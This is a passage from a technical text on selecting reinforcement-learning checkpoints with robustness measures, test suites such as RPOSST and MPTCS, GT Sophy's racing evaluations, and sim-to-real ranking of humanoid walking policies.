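*E* is the number of environments, μₑ and σₑ are the mean and standard deviation in environment *e*, and μ̄ is the overall mean. The first sum is the variance between rollouts, and the second is the variance between environments.

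A policy that succeeds in half its rollouts in each of five environments has the same average success rate as one whose success rates are 100%, 100%, 50%, 0% and 0%. Both also have a total variance of 0.25, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. All of the first policy's variance is between rollouts in the same environment, while 0.20 of the second's is between environments. If attempts are independent, the operator of the first policy can try again after a failure. Retrying doesn't help the second policy in the two environments where it always fails, but the operator can keep the robot out of them.

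Once each cell of the matrix holds a score, several measures can summarise a column. Write *S* for the score of checkpoint *k* in environment variation *e*:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Mean}_k&=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}S_{e,k}\\
\text{Worst}_k&=\min_e S_{e,k}\\
\text{CVaR}_{q,k}&=\text{mean of the } qE \text{ lowest scores } S_{e,k}\\
\text{Passed}_k&=\frac{\text{number of variations with } S_{e,k}\ge c}{E}\\
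\text{Maximum regret}_k&=\max_e\left(\max_j S_{e,j}-S_{e,k}\right)
\end{aligned}$$

The CVaR line assumes that *qE* is a whole number. In the next line, *c* is a pass mark. Regret in the last line is relative to the best candidate.

### Three checkpoints in five environments

The invented matrix below shows how these measures can conflict. Each cell is the percentage of rollouts in which a walking robot completed its course.

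| Environment variation | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Checkpoint C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 98 | 82 | 88 |
| Low friction | 90 | 76 | 86 |
| Payload | 85 | 74 | 84 |
| Delay | 80 | 70 | 82 |
| Pushes | 22 | 60 | 45 |

| Measure | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Checkpoint C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal score | 98 | 82 | 88 | A |
| Mean | 75 | 72.4 | 77 | C |
| Worst score | 22 | 60 | 45 | B |
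| CVaR, worst 40% | 51 | 65 | 63.5 | B |
| Variations passed, pass mark 60 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | B |
| Maximum regret | 38 | 16 | 15 | C |

Choosing A by its nominal score is sensible if the robot will work only in conditions like those it trained in. Choosing C by the mean treats all five variations as equally common and lets good results in one make up for bad results in another. If the operator knows how often each variation occurs, a weighted mean is better. If the four variations other than pushes are equally common, A has the highest weighted mean when pushes make up less than about 12% of the robot's work, C when they make up between 12% and 39%, and B when they make up more than that.

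The worst score can be calculated without knowing how often each variation occurs. It suits an operator who has no idea how often people will push the robot, or for whom a fall is so harmful that frequency hardly matters. However, B does worse than both other checkpoints in four of the five variations, and the worst score does not reflect this.

CVaR is a compromise, and its result depends on the chosen fraction. With five variations, the worst 20% is the lowest score. At 40%, CVaR averages the two lowest scores and B ranks first by a small margin, while at 60% C ranks first with 70.3 to B's 68. *R2L* (2025) lists the quantile alongside CVaR as another risk measure. For the worst 40%, the quantile is the second-lowest score, which is 80 for A, 70 for B and 82 for C. C ranks just above A, and B ranks last, because the quantile does not depend on how far the lowest score falls.

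The share of variations passed depends just as much on the pass mark. B ranks first with a pass mark of 60, C with 82 and A with 85. A pass mark is useful when it reflects a real requirement, such as a minimum success rate in a contract, but an arbitrary one can determine which policy ranks first.

Computing the LCB for each column shows the weakness of the MAD again. Across the five variations, the MAD is 5 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. By this measure C is the steadiest checkpoint and has the highest LCB for every weight, even though its success rate falls to 45% under pushes. With the standard deviation (27 for A, 7 for B and 16 for C), B has the highest LCB for any weight above about 0.5. A single bad row barely affects the MAD, but finding such a row may be the reason for testing in varied environments.

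Ranks can be misleading in a similar way. Chan and colleagues rank algorithms within each task and average the ranks, because returns from different tasks are hard to compare. Here A has the best average rank (1.6, compared with 1.8 for C and 2.6 for B) because its third place under pushes counts the same whether it trails by one point or by 38.

### Regret and impossible variations

Maximum regret suits an operator who accepts that some conditions are harder than others and wants to avoid a policy that does badly where another would have done well. It favours C by one point, but that difference is too small to be reliable because, with 100 rollouts per cell, the 15-point gap between B and C under pushes has a standard error of about 7 points.

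The choice also depends on which candidates are in the matrix, including those the rule would not choose, such as A. If the engineer deletes A, the best scores in the first three rows fall to 88, 86 and 84. B's maximum regret drops from 16 to 12 while C's stays at 15, so the rule now chooses B instead of C.

Measuring regret against the best attainable score avoids this, but that score is usually unknown. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate regret by training a second agent in the same environments and subtracting the first agent's return from the second's. In the example, a specialist might succeed in 95% of rollouts under pushes. The maximum regret would then be 73 for A, 35 for B and 50 for C, which clearly favors B. Comparing the three candidates only with each other did not show that all of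 them cope badly with pushes.

Maximum regret can still distinguish between checkpoints when the matrix contains an impossible variation. Suppose a sixth row has motors too weak to lift the robot's legs, and all three checkpoints score 0. Their worst scores are now all 0, so the worst score no longer distinguishes between them. Their regret in the new row is also 0, so their maximum regrets remain 38, 16 and 15.

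The distortion can be worse if the score is the distance covered, because falls then get slightly different scores. For example, a useless policy that always topples forward might get 10 points in every variation, while a competent policy gets 90 wherever walking is possible and 0 where it is not. The useless policy has the better worst score, 10 to 0, but its maximum regret is 80, compared with 10 for the competent policy.

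Dennis and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose that every return is either a success or a failure, that the gap between the two groups is wider than the range within either, and that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Then minimising the maximum regret always selects such a policy. Choosing the policy with the highest mean does not guarantee this. For example, a policy that scores 100 in four variations and fails with 10 in the fifth has a mean of 82, which is higher than the mean of a policy that succeeds with 80 in all five.

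The researchers developed their approach for training, where an adversary designs environments to expose the learner's weaknesses. An adversary that simply minimises the learner's return can succeed by building mazes with unreachable goals. If it maximises regret instead, it gets no reward for an unsolvable maze, because the second agent fails there too. An engineer assembling a test suite faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because nobody may know in advance which extreme settings a policy can survive.

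### The minimum over a few rollouts

The worst score can also be useful within a single environment. *For SALE* uses it in TD7, an algorithm that extends TD3, to protect the final result from sudden drops in performance. Late in long TD3 runs, there was about a 30% chance that at least one of the next ten evaluations would be 50% worse than the current one.

TD7 keeps one stored checkpoint and tests new policies against it as follows.

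1. Stop training and run the current policy for up to 20 episodes.
2. End the test as soon as one episode scores no higher than the stored checkpoint's minimum.
3. If the policy completes all 20 episodes with a higher minimum, store it as the new checkpoint.
4. Resume training with as many updates as there were steps in the test.

The test episodes also supply training data, so they require no extra interaction with the environment. Because the policy stays fixed during the test, all 20 scores come from the same policy, unlike the scores used by the training-data rule.

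The researchers write that the mean over as many trials as possible would be the best criterion if the number of trials were not limited. They prefer the minimum because they can run only a handful of trials, and it penalises policies that do well on average but occasionally fail badly. The minimum also makes it safe to stop testing a candidate once an episode's return falls below the stored minimum, because later episodes could raise the candidate's mean but not its minimum.

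The minimum return is noisier than the mean. Suppose a policy's returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Increasing the number of rollouts from five to 20 reduces the standard error of the mean from 4.5 to 2.2, but it reduces the standard deviation of the minimum only from 6.7 to 5.3. The expected minimum also falls, from about 88 to 81, so minimums are comparable only between policies tested with the same number of rollouts. Rare failures make the minimum even less reliable. If a policy fails in 15% of rollouts and scores 100 in the rest, five rollouts will include no failures 44% of the time, and the minimum will then be 100.

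In TD7, a minimum return that is high by luck keeps harming checkpoint selection because later policies have to beat it. During the first 750,000 steps, the algorithm tests each policy in only one episode, since long tests delay early learning. With tests of up to 50 episodes from the start, the return on HalfCheetah after 300,000 steps was 6,658 instead of 15,031. When the longer tests begin, TD7 multiplies the stored score by 0.9 because luck in a single episode may have raised it.

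The researchers compared the average returns after five million steps from choosing policies by their minimum return, choosing them by their mean return over 20 episodes, and always using the latest policy.

| Task | Best minimum | Best mean | Latest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 18,165 | 18,137 | 18,328 |
| Hopper | 4,075 | 4,061 | 3,851 |
| Walker2d | 7,397 | 7,347 | 6,519 |
| Ant | 10,133 | 9,866 | 10,388 |
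| Humanoid | 10,281 | 9,850 | 9,521 |

Storing a checkpoint clearly helped on Walker2d. The minimum scored slightly higher than the mean on all five tasks, but the differences are well within the uncertainty of ten runs. The comparison is also a weak test of the minimum's main purpose, because each figure is an average over episodes. A policy that earned nothing in one rollout out of 50 would lose only about 2% of its average return.

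## Choosing racing policies for Gran Turismo with a suite of tests

In 2021, Sony AI had to choose a handful of policies from thousands of saved ones to race against four of the world's best players of Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation driving game. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett et al., 2022) describes how the team trained and selected this agent, GT Sophy. The policies had to do more than drive fast laps, because each race put four copies of GT Sophy on the track with four humans, and stewards penalised drivers for causing collisions.

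The training reward could only approximate the stewards' rules. GT Sophy earned reward for progress along the track and for gaining ground on opponents, and lost reward for leaving the course, hitting walls and colliding with other cars. Stewards judge a collision by its context, but the game only reports that two cars touched. When the researchers tried to build blame into the reward, test drivers and stewards found the resulting policies much too aggressive. The researchers settled on a penalty for every collision, regardless of fault, and an extra one for the kinds that stewards would probably punish. So a policy's return was only a rough guide to how it would do in a real race.

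The policy also kept changing after its average performance levelled off. One important skill is the slipstream pass, in which a car follows closely behind another to reduce air resistance and then pulls out to overtake. The success rate in a test of this skill rose and fell between checkpoints. A later policy might be slightly better at the slipstream pass but slightly worse in a chicane, a tight sequence of bends.

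### From thousands of policies to a few

For the second of the two 2021 events, Wurman and colleagues narrowed down the candidates in six steps.

1. They saved policies at regular intervals and ran each one in a single race scenario against other AI drivers, recording lap times, collisions and departures from the course.
2. They kept the policies on the Pareto frontier. A policy is on this frontier if no other policy is at least as good on every measure and better on one.
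3. They ran the remaining policies through an "n-athlon", a fixed set of scenarios for lap speed and for tactical skills such as starting and using the slipstream. All the scores went into one ranked spreadsheet.
4. A committee studied the spreadsheet, plots and videos and picked a small set of policies that seemed the most competitive and best behaved.
5. Each pair of these policies met in several races with the scoring system of the real event, and the committee compared team scores and collisions.
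6. The finalists raced against test drivers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, whose impressions counted in the final decision.

The n-athlon spreadsheet is a results matrix with racing scenarios as its environment variations. With the Pareto filter that comes before it, nobody needs to decide how many tenths of a second a collision is worth. But the filter removes only clearly inferior policies, so the fastest policy stays on the frontier however often it crashes. The committee had to weigh speed against collisions later.

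The tests needed human drivers because policies behave differently when they race only against copies of themselves. Eight GT Sophy cars might get through the first chicane at the Circuit de la Sarthe fairly smoothly, but the start was always chaotic when humans were racing too. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), tests one week before the first event showed GT Sophy crashing into opponents on purpose and blocking aggressively. Polyphony Digital's human testers warned that stewards would disqualify it, and the team changed the reward and trained new agents within the week.

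### What the July race exposed

The first event, on 2 July 2021, had three races. First place earned 10 points and last place 1, with double points for the final race, at Sarthe. GT Sophy won the first two races and led by 40 points to 38, but the humans finished first, second, fifth and seventh at Sarthe and won the event 86 to 70. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) describes three faults that the team found afterwards.

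One GT Sophy car used two policies, a fast one for driving alone and a more cautious one for traffic. It spun off the track because it switched to the cautious policy mid-turn, at a speed and position that policy could not handle. Testing each policy separately from its own starting positions could easily miss such a failure. The team replaced the two policies with one that used a deeper network.

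GT Sophy also failed to catch the leaders, although its solo laps were fast enough. The car that had spun off drove the fastest lap of the race once it was alone, which gave the team a clue. The team then built a test with an opponent about 60 metres ahead, and GT Sophy slowed down for no good reason, as it had in the race. Its training data contained few situations with an opponent 30 to 75 metres ahead, and the policy relied too much on an input that indicated only whether any car was within 75 metres. The team removed that input, added training scenarios at these distances and added "slowdown" tests for every track to the evaluation suite.

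GT Sophy lost second place at Sarthe because of the last fault. One of its cars overtook Tomoaki Yamanaka on the final lap, but braked when he attacked again and let him pass easily. Its training opponents had been too slow to fight back after it overtook them, so it had little experience of this situation. The team trained stronger opponents and added a test that reproduced Yamanaka's pass, which helped them discard policies that gave way too easily.

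Both new tests show the limits of the earlier suite. A policy could have fast solo laps and good slipstream passes but still lose time behind a distant car. The earlier scores did not reveal this, and the team discovered the missing scenario only after a race against unfamiliar opponents.

### The October rematch

On 21 October, GT Sophy won the rematch 104 to 52 on the same tracks, with the same cars and against the same drivers. It took the top two places in every race. At Sarthe, one of its cars collided with a human driver in the first chicane, fell to last place and still won.

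We can't tell from this result how much the better tests contributed, because the team changed almost everything else too. They enlarged the network, altered inputs and rewards, rebalanced the training scenarios and improved the training opponents. To isolate the effect of the tests, they would have had to use the July tests to choose one set of the policies saved for October and the October tests to choose another, then race both sets against the same humans. The rematch also favoured the new tests, because it repeated the conditions in which the team had found the faults.

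In the official race at Sarthe, the team used one policy for the chaotic start and a slightly more competitive one after the first 2,100 metres. In a friendly race afterwards, GT Sophy used the starting policy for the whole distance, with similar results. The two chosen policies therefore probably performed about equally well, although one extra race is very little evidence.

### Replacing a large pool with a short test

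A team has to run each scenario it adds to its suite on every candidate policy. For the commercial version of GT Sophy, Sony AI ran automated tests on more than 1,000 PlayStations in parallel. A team can run fewer tests by finding a few whose combined score closely matches that of the whole suite. Morrill, Walsh and colleagues (2023), several of whom had also worked on GT Sophy, developed a method for this called RPOSST (robust population optimization for a small set of test cases) in *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection*.

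RPOSST starts from a results matrix with one row per test in the pool and one column per tuning policy. Tuning policies are existing policies that the designer runs on every test in order to learn which tests are informative. Write *S* for the score of policy *k* on test *e*, as before. The full test gives each row a weight *w*, and the short test has its own weights *ŵ*, which are zero for all but a few rows. The loss for one policy is the difference between its two weighted averages:

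$$\ell(\hat w;k,w)=\left|\sum_e \hat w_e S_{e,k}-\sum_e w_e S_{e,k}\right|$$

The following invented example has four tests and three policies.

| Test | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| T2 | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| T3 | 90 | 80 | 20 |
| T4 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Average of all four | 75 | 60 | 35 |

There are six ways to keep two of the four tests. With equal weights, they produce these scores.

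| Short test | P1 | P2 | P3 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 and T2 | 80 | 65 | 35 | 5 |
| T1 and T3 | 90 | 85 | 25 | 25 |
| T1 and T4 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 5 |
| T2 and T3 | 80 | 60 | 30 | 5 |
| T2 and T4 | 60 | 35 | 45 | 25 |
| T3 and T4 | 70 | 55 | 35 | 5 |

T1 and T2 together rank all three policies correctly, with errors of at most 5 points, although T1 alone cannot separate P1 from P2 and T2 alone cannot separate P2 from P3. T2 and T4 together rank P3 above P2, even though P2 is 25 points better over the whole pool. Putting about 36% of the weight on T1 and 64% on T2 reduces the largest error for that pair from 5 points to about 2.

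If every candidate's score on the short test is within 5 points of its score on the full test, the policy that scores highest on the short test is at most 10 points worse than the best policy on the full test. This is because the short test may overrate the chosen policy by up to 5 points and underrate the best one by up to 5.

### The adversary and k-of-N robustness

The designer of a short test doesn't know which policies it will have to score later, or which tests will matter most. For example, the makers of a racing game may decide to punish off-track driving more severely. RPOSST therefore looks for a short test that works reasonably well with each of several possible sets of weights for the full test.

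Suppose T4 may become twice as important as each of the other tests. If it does, the full scores become 70, 54 and 38. T1 with T2 still gives 80, 65 and 35, so its largest error rises from 5 to 11. T3 with T4 errs by at most 3 under the new weights and 5 under the old ones, so it is the safest of the six equally weighted pairs.

Morrill and colleagues treat the search as a repeated game between the designer and an adversary. Each round has four steps.

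1. The designer proposes a short test and its weights.
2. The computer draws *N* random combinations of a tuning policy and a set of weights for the full test.
3. The adversary keeps the *k* combinations for which the short test has the largest errors.
4. The designer pays the average of those errors and adjusts the weights of the short test to reduce it.

RPOSST takes this criterion, called *k*-of-*N* robustness, from *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* (Chen and Bowling, 2012). The two numbers control how pessimistic the designer is. In the example, T3 with T4 has errors of 5, 5 and 0 under the old weights and 0, 1 and 3 under the new ones. If all six combinations are equally likely, the average error is 2.3. With *k* = 1 and *N* = 2, the adversary keeps the worse of two random draws, and the expected error is 3.5. With *k* = 1 and *N* = 100, it is almost 5, the largest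 error. If *k* equals *N*, the adversary has no choice to make and the designer minimises the average.

When *N* grows without limit and the ratio *k*/*N* stays fixed, the criterion becomes the CVaR of the errors, which is the average over the worst fraction of combinations. Morrill and colleagues used the worst 1% in their experiments. This version needs no random draws, because a computer can calculate the average exactly from all the combinations.

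They recommend letting the adversary see which tests the designer has chosen before it responds. The designer's best choice is then a short, fixed test, so policies scored months apart remain comparable. If the adversary has to move without seeing the tests, the designer benefits from drawing different ones each time, which makes scores hard to compare.

The recommended version tunes the weights for every possible combination of tests, so it is practical only for suites with very few tests. A pool of 46 tests contains 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples. For larger suites, the designer can add a few tests at a time, though this may reduce accuracy.

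### Forty-six opponents reduced to two

Morrill and colleagues tried the method on one-on-one races in Gran Turismo 7. They took 43 checkpoints from a single training run and added three of the game's built-in drivers. Each of the 46 policies was both a candidate and a test opponent. Every pair of different policies raced 20 times, swapping starting sides halfway, and the win rates filled the matrix.

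The researchers then hid the columns of a random fifth of the policies, used RPOSST to choose two opponents from the remaining data, and measured how well the short test scored the hidden policies. They did this for 100 random splits, and RPOSST chose the same pair, opponents 16 and 41, in 90 of them.

These opponents complement each other much as T1 and T2 do. Opponent 41 wins about half its races, so it splits the candidates roughly in half. Opponent 16 is weaker, so losing to it identifies the worst candidates, while the best beat it almost every time. Policies 1, 29 and 43 came out strongest against these two opponents, as they did against the full set of 46. Policy 1 was a built-in driver in an overpowered car, and the other two were trained.

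At 20 races per opponent, testing a new policy against two opponents instead of 46 takes 40 races instead of 920. But the score is noisier. The standard error of the average win rate can reach about 8 percentage points with two opponents, compared with less than 2 with 46. An engineer who has to distinguish between several strong policies should use some of the 880 races saved to repeat the test.

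Choosing the same pair in 90 splits shows that the method is stable, but not that the pair is the right one. A simpler method, which adds one test at a time to minimise the largest error, was almost as consistent, choosing opponents 32 and 39 in 87 splits. The errors on hidden policies are better evidence for RPOSST, which did about as well as the best alternatives on most of them and noticeably better on the four combinations of hidden policy and weights that were hardest to score.

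The advantage disappeared when the researchers changed the scoring so that both drivers received −1 for any collision. All the methods then had similar errors, which were higher than for win rates alone. This is a significant weakness when choosing a policy like GT Sophy, which had to avoid collisions as well as win.

The researchers also used results from two computer poker competitions. For the 15 programs in the 2017 competition, RPOSST clearly had the lowest error on the hardest cases. Its ability to weight the two tests unequally helped. For the 12 programs in the 2012 competition, RPOSST was one of several methods with similarly low errors.

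### What the guarantee covers

Morrill and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, RPOSST comes close to the lowest *k*-of-*N* error possible on the tuning policies for a short test of the chosen size. This is certain in the CVaR version and holds with high probability in the version with random draws. The lowest possible error may still be large if no two or three tests represent the pool well.

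RPOSST also measures error against its pool of tests, which may be incomplete. If Sony AI had used it before July 2021 with a pool that contained no distant opponent, even a short test that perfectly reproduced the pool's scores would have missed GT Sophy's habit of slowing down.

The guarantee also depends on the policies. It extends to a new candidate if the candidate's column of scores is a weighted average of the tuning policies' columns, and the candidate's error then cannot exceed the largest error among those policies. A new policy P4 that scores 80, 80, 20 and 20 on the four example tests does not meet this condition. Its full average is 50, but the short test made up of T1 and T2 gives it 80. That is an error of 30 points, compared with at most 5 on the tuning policies. The short test also ties P4 with P1, whose full average is 75.

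Almost all the policies in the racing experiment came from one training run, mostly at intervals of 75 training epochs, so a hidden checkpoint usually had close neighbours among the tuning policies. The results therefore support using RPOSST for further checkpoints from a similar run, but they give less reason to trust it after a change of reward that produces a different driving style. For this reason, Morrill and colleagues recommend a diverse set of tuning policies, for example from one run that produces aggressive drivers and another that produces polite ones.

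### Tests that are difficult, solvable and varied

A team may also want a reusable suite for finding weaknesses instead of estimating an average. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, propose Multi-Policy Test Case Selection (MPTCS) for this purpose. Most testing methods in the field search for failures of one particular policy, and those failures may be irrelevant to the next one. MPTCS runs a group of strong policies on each candidate test and keeps tests that many of them fail. For a group of *m* policies, the difficulty of a test is

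$$\text{difficulty}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\text{number of policies that fail}}{m} & \text{if at least one policy passes}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if all fail}\end{cases}$$

The second line excludes tests that may be impossible, such as a game position where the player cannot avoid dying. It can also exclude a solvable test that is too hard for the whole group.

To keep the suite varied, MPTCS sorts tests into a grid and retains only the hardest one in each cell. One axis measures how much observations differ when the policies continue from the same position, and the other measures how confident the policies are in their choice of action.

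Betten and colleagues tested the method on simplified versions of four Atari games. They trained more than 100 PPO policies per game, used 15 strong ones to select tests, and measured the failure rates of 20 others of similar strength. A policy failed a test if its game ended within ten steps. They compared MPTCS with a baseline that chose solvable tests a single policy had failed. The table shows how many percentage points higher the failure rate was with MPTCS than with the baseline, for candidate tests from two sources.

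| Source of candidate tests | Asterix | Breakout | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 23 | 15 | 14 | 6 |
| MDPFuzz | 5 | 17 | 10 | 6 |

The genetic algorithm already used the difficulty score to generate its tests, while MDPFuzz searched only for failures of one policy. The MDPFuzz row is therefore closer to what a team would gain by filtering the output of an existing testing tool. About 40% to 90% of the original failures were confirmed as solvable, depending on the game and the source, so a suite built without checking solvability may contain many impossible tests.

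Larger selection groups produced harder suites, but the gains shrank as the groups grew. The highest possible difficulty for a group of *m* policies is (*m* − 1)/*m*, which rises from 50% with two policies to 67% with three, but only from 93.3% with 15 to 93.8% with 16. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of policies.

The grid mattered because selecting tests by difficulty alone can produce many versions of the same problem. When the researchers took the 2,500 most difficult tests in Asterix, one of the 20 evaluation policies accounted for 91% of all passes. With the grid, passes were spread almost evenly among the policies. In Space Invaders, the grid raised the number of distinct observations per test from about 2 to 31. Breakout was the exception, with slightly fewer distinct observations when the grid was used.

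Difficult tests are not necessarily best for choosing a checkpoint. If 14 of 15 policies fail a test, it separates the one success from the 14 failures but does not rank the failures. It distinguishes 14 of the 105 pairs of policies, whereas a test that seven policies fail distinguishes 56. Opponent 41 was useful in the racing experiment because it divided the candidates in this way.

The four-test example shows the same difference. With a pass mark of 60, T2 has the highest difficulty because only P1 passes it. All three policies fail T4, so MPTCS would give it a difficulty of 0 and discard it. Yet T3 and T4 were the safest pair for reproducing the full scores, because P2 scores 20 points less than the others on T4, even though all three fail it.

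Betten and colleagues measured how often policies failed their suites, but not whether the suites led to better choices of policy. Because the tests are deliberately hard, a 90% failure rate on such a suite is weak evidence of how often a policy would fail in ordinary play. An engineer could use MPTCS to add difficult situations to a pool and RPOSST to find a short test that represents the enlarged pool, though neither study tried this.

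## Predicting which checkpoints perform best on a real humanoid robot

Sony AI tested its racing policies in the same game in which they later raced. Robot engineers can rarely do this, because they fill the results matrix in a simulator and then run the chosen policy on a real robot. The simulator only approximates the robot, so the checkpoint with the best simulated scores may not perform best in reality. Khor and Weng studied this problem in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025), using walking policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. They describe the usual practice as cherry-picking, in which engineers take several policies with high training rewards, try them on the robot, and keep one that walks well.

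### Two groups of late checkpoints

Khor and Weng ran Unitree's public training program twice in the simulator Isaac Gym, changing only the random seed. In one run, the average reward peaked around iteration 3,000, dipped slightly and then stayed within a narrow range until iteration 20,000. They took their candidate policies from parts of the runs where the reward had levelled off, so the training curve was little help in choosing among them.

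Thirteen of these policies stepped in place on the real robot without disturbance. Another five walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The second group was smaller because its tests were riskier for the robot.

The researchers then tried to predict both rankings with three tests in MuJoCo, a different simulator from the one used for training.

- The matched test reproduced the undisturbed stepping as closely as possible.
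- The push test applied forces of up to 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water, to the ankles and feet. It contained no foam, baseballs or frisbees.
- The attacker test paired each policy with a second network, trained to disturb that particular policy with limited forces on its joints and body parts.

They scored the policies with two reward functions. The performance reward favours an upright torso, slow torso rotation, moderate joint positions, low joint speeds and small hip angles, and adds a bonus for staying up. It omits the parts of the training reward that depend on the pelvis's position and speed, which the robot cannot measure directly. The stability reward uses only the two torso terms.

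The ranking on the robot is an estimate. Khor and Weng collected data until the 95% confidence interval for each average reward was narrow enough, for example ±3% of the average. Two late checkpoints can easily differ by less than that, so even a perfect predictor might not reproduce the measured order.

### Reweighting the simulated states

Khor and Weng's own predictor uses the states recorded in a simulated test to calculate how low the average reward could fall if the robot spent more time in low-reward states. It needs no additional simulation.

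Write *q*(*s*) for the share of recorded moments in state *s*, ψ(*s*) for the reward in that state, and ρ(*s*) for a new share that the computer may choose. The worst-case estimate is the solution of this problem:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{\rho}\quad & \sum_s \psi(s)\,\rho(s)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_s \rho(s)=1,\qquad 0\le\rho(s)\le 1,\\
& \sum_s\left(\frac{\rho(s)^2}{q(s)}-\rho(s)\right)\le k
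\end{aligned}$$

The condition with *k* limits how far the new shares can move from the simulated ones. Its left side is 0 when the shares are the same and is an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Khor and Weng use this bound because it makes the problem convex, so a solver can find the true minimum. They also describe each state only by its reward terms, rounded to a fixed number of decimals, to keep the number of states manageable.

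In an invented example, an uneven policy earns a reward of 1 in 90% of moments and 0 in the other 10%, for an average of 0.9, while a steady policy earns 0.85 at every moment. With *k* = 0.44, the computer can raise the share of zero-reward moments from 10% to 30%, which lowers the uneven policy's worst-case estimate to 0.7. The steady policy's estimate stays at 0.85 because its reward never varies. For any *k* above about 0.03, the steady policy has the higher worst-case estimate, even though its plain average is lower.

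For small *k*, the solution has a simple form:

$$\text{worst-case estimate}=\mu_q-\sqrt{k}\,\sigma_q$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the simulated reward, so the formula is a lower confidence bound set √*k* standard deviations below the mean. It is no longer exact once *k* is large enough to reduce the share of some high-reward states to zero. Even then, the estimate is no higher than the average reward over the worst 1/(1 + *k*) of moments, which is the worst 29% for *k* = 2.5 and 14% for *k* = 6.

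This estimate uses the spread between moments, whereas the robustness measures for whole episodes use the spread between rollouts. A policy that wobbles briefly in every rollout can therefore get the same estimate as one that performs badly throughout a tenth of its rollouts. The calculation uses no data from the real robot, so it can improve the prediction only if policies with more bad moments in simulation tend to lose more performance on the robot.

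### How well the rankings agreed

Khor and Weng compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark that also compares simulated with real results, gives the formula:

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{N}d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

*N* is the number of policies, and *d* is the difference between a policy's two ranks. The table shows the correlations with the ranking on the robot.

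| Test on the robot | Reward | Simulated test | Plain average | Worst-case estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping in place, 13 policies | Performance | Matched | Below 0.25 | Up to 0.55 |
| Stepping in place, 13 policies | Performance | Attacker | Below 0.25 | – |
| Rough ground, 5 policies | Performance | Pushes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rough ground, 5 policies | Stability | Pushes | −0.3 | Up to 0.9 |
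| Rough ground, 5 policies | Stability | Matched | −0.3 | 0.3 |

In the stepping test, training reward correlated negatively with performance on the real robot, so choosing the late checkpoint with the highest training reward would have been no better than guessing.

The improvement from −0.3 to 0.9 is large, but it comes from only five policies, which have 120 possible orders. One of these matches the robot's ranking exactly, and four others differ from it only by a swap of two neighbours, which gives a correlation of 0.9. A random guess would therefore reach 0.9 or more in 5 of 120 cases, or about 4%. It would reach 0.3 or more in 41 of 120 cases, so the rise from −0.3 to 0.3 in the last row is hardly evidence of an improvement. The initial −0.3 is equally weak evidence that the simulator ranks policies wrongly.

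The choice of *k* makes these figures more optimistic, because Khor and Weng tried a range of values and compared each resulting estimate with the robot's ranking. The correlation of 0.55 comes from *k* = 2.5, the best value for the stepping test, but an engineer cannot know which value is best before testing the policies on the robot. About 3% of random orderings of 13 policies reach 0.55, and the chance is higher when someone can pick the best of several values of *k*. An approximate 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about 0 to 0.85, so 0.55 is not clearly higher than the correlation for the plain average.

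The estimate never ranked the policies less accurately than the plain average in these comparisons. With the push test and the stability reward, the correlation was positive for every *k* the researchers tried. A fairer test would choose *k* using one group of policies and then apply it to another. Khor and Weng had two groups, but they say the best value is hard to determine and leave the choice to the user.

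Rank correlation also gives the same weight to every part of the list, although the engineer will install only one policy. A correlation of 0.9 could mean that the predictor swapped the worst two policies, which wouldn't affect the engineer's choice, or the best two, which might greatly reduce the reward on the robot.

### Pushes and trained attackers

The push test gave the strongest result in the study. With the performance reward, it ranked the five policies in the same order as their results on the robot on rough ground, a match with a 1 in 120 probability by chance. Simulated pushes can therefore sometimes predict performance on terrain that the simulator does not contain. With the stability reward, the same test on the same policies gave a correlation of −0.3. Khor and Weng attribute the perfect match to the performance reward's balance of stability, efficiency and posture. Perhaps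 posture and joint motion transfer to the robot more reliably than torso sway, which depends heavily on how the feet meet the ground.

The attacker test was slightly worse than the matched test at predicting how the policies ranked in undisturbed stepping. This is understandable because an attacker searches for the disturbance that a policy handles worst, and a robot stepping in place on a flat floor may never experience anything similar. Each policy also faced its own attacker, so a policy could score well because its attacker had learned badly. Attackers are useful for exposing weaknesses, but this result doesn't support using them to rank policies for a robot that will work in mild conditions.

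Plots of the left hip joint show another problem. The simulated pushes drove the joint through a wider and less regular range of movement than the real disturbances did, and the attacker made the policy fail within ten seconds. Khor and Weng conclude that undisturbed simulation predicts performance on rough ground better than simulation with pushes, but their correlations don't support this. The two tests tied at −0.3 with the stability reward, and after reweighting the push test reached 0.9 and the undisturbed test 0.3.

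### Gaps in the proof

Khor and Weng also claim to prove that the worst-case estimate is at least as likely as the plain simulated average to put two policies in the right order, for every *k* and however inaccurate the simulator is. Applying the proof to the two invented policies reveals a problem in each of its three steps.

1. The proof claims that reweighting never increases the variance of the reward. For the uneven policy, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 before reweighting. When the share of good moments falls to 0.7, the variance rises to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.
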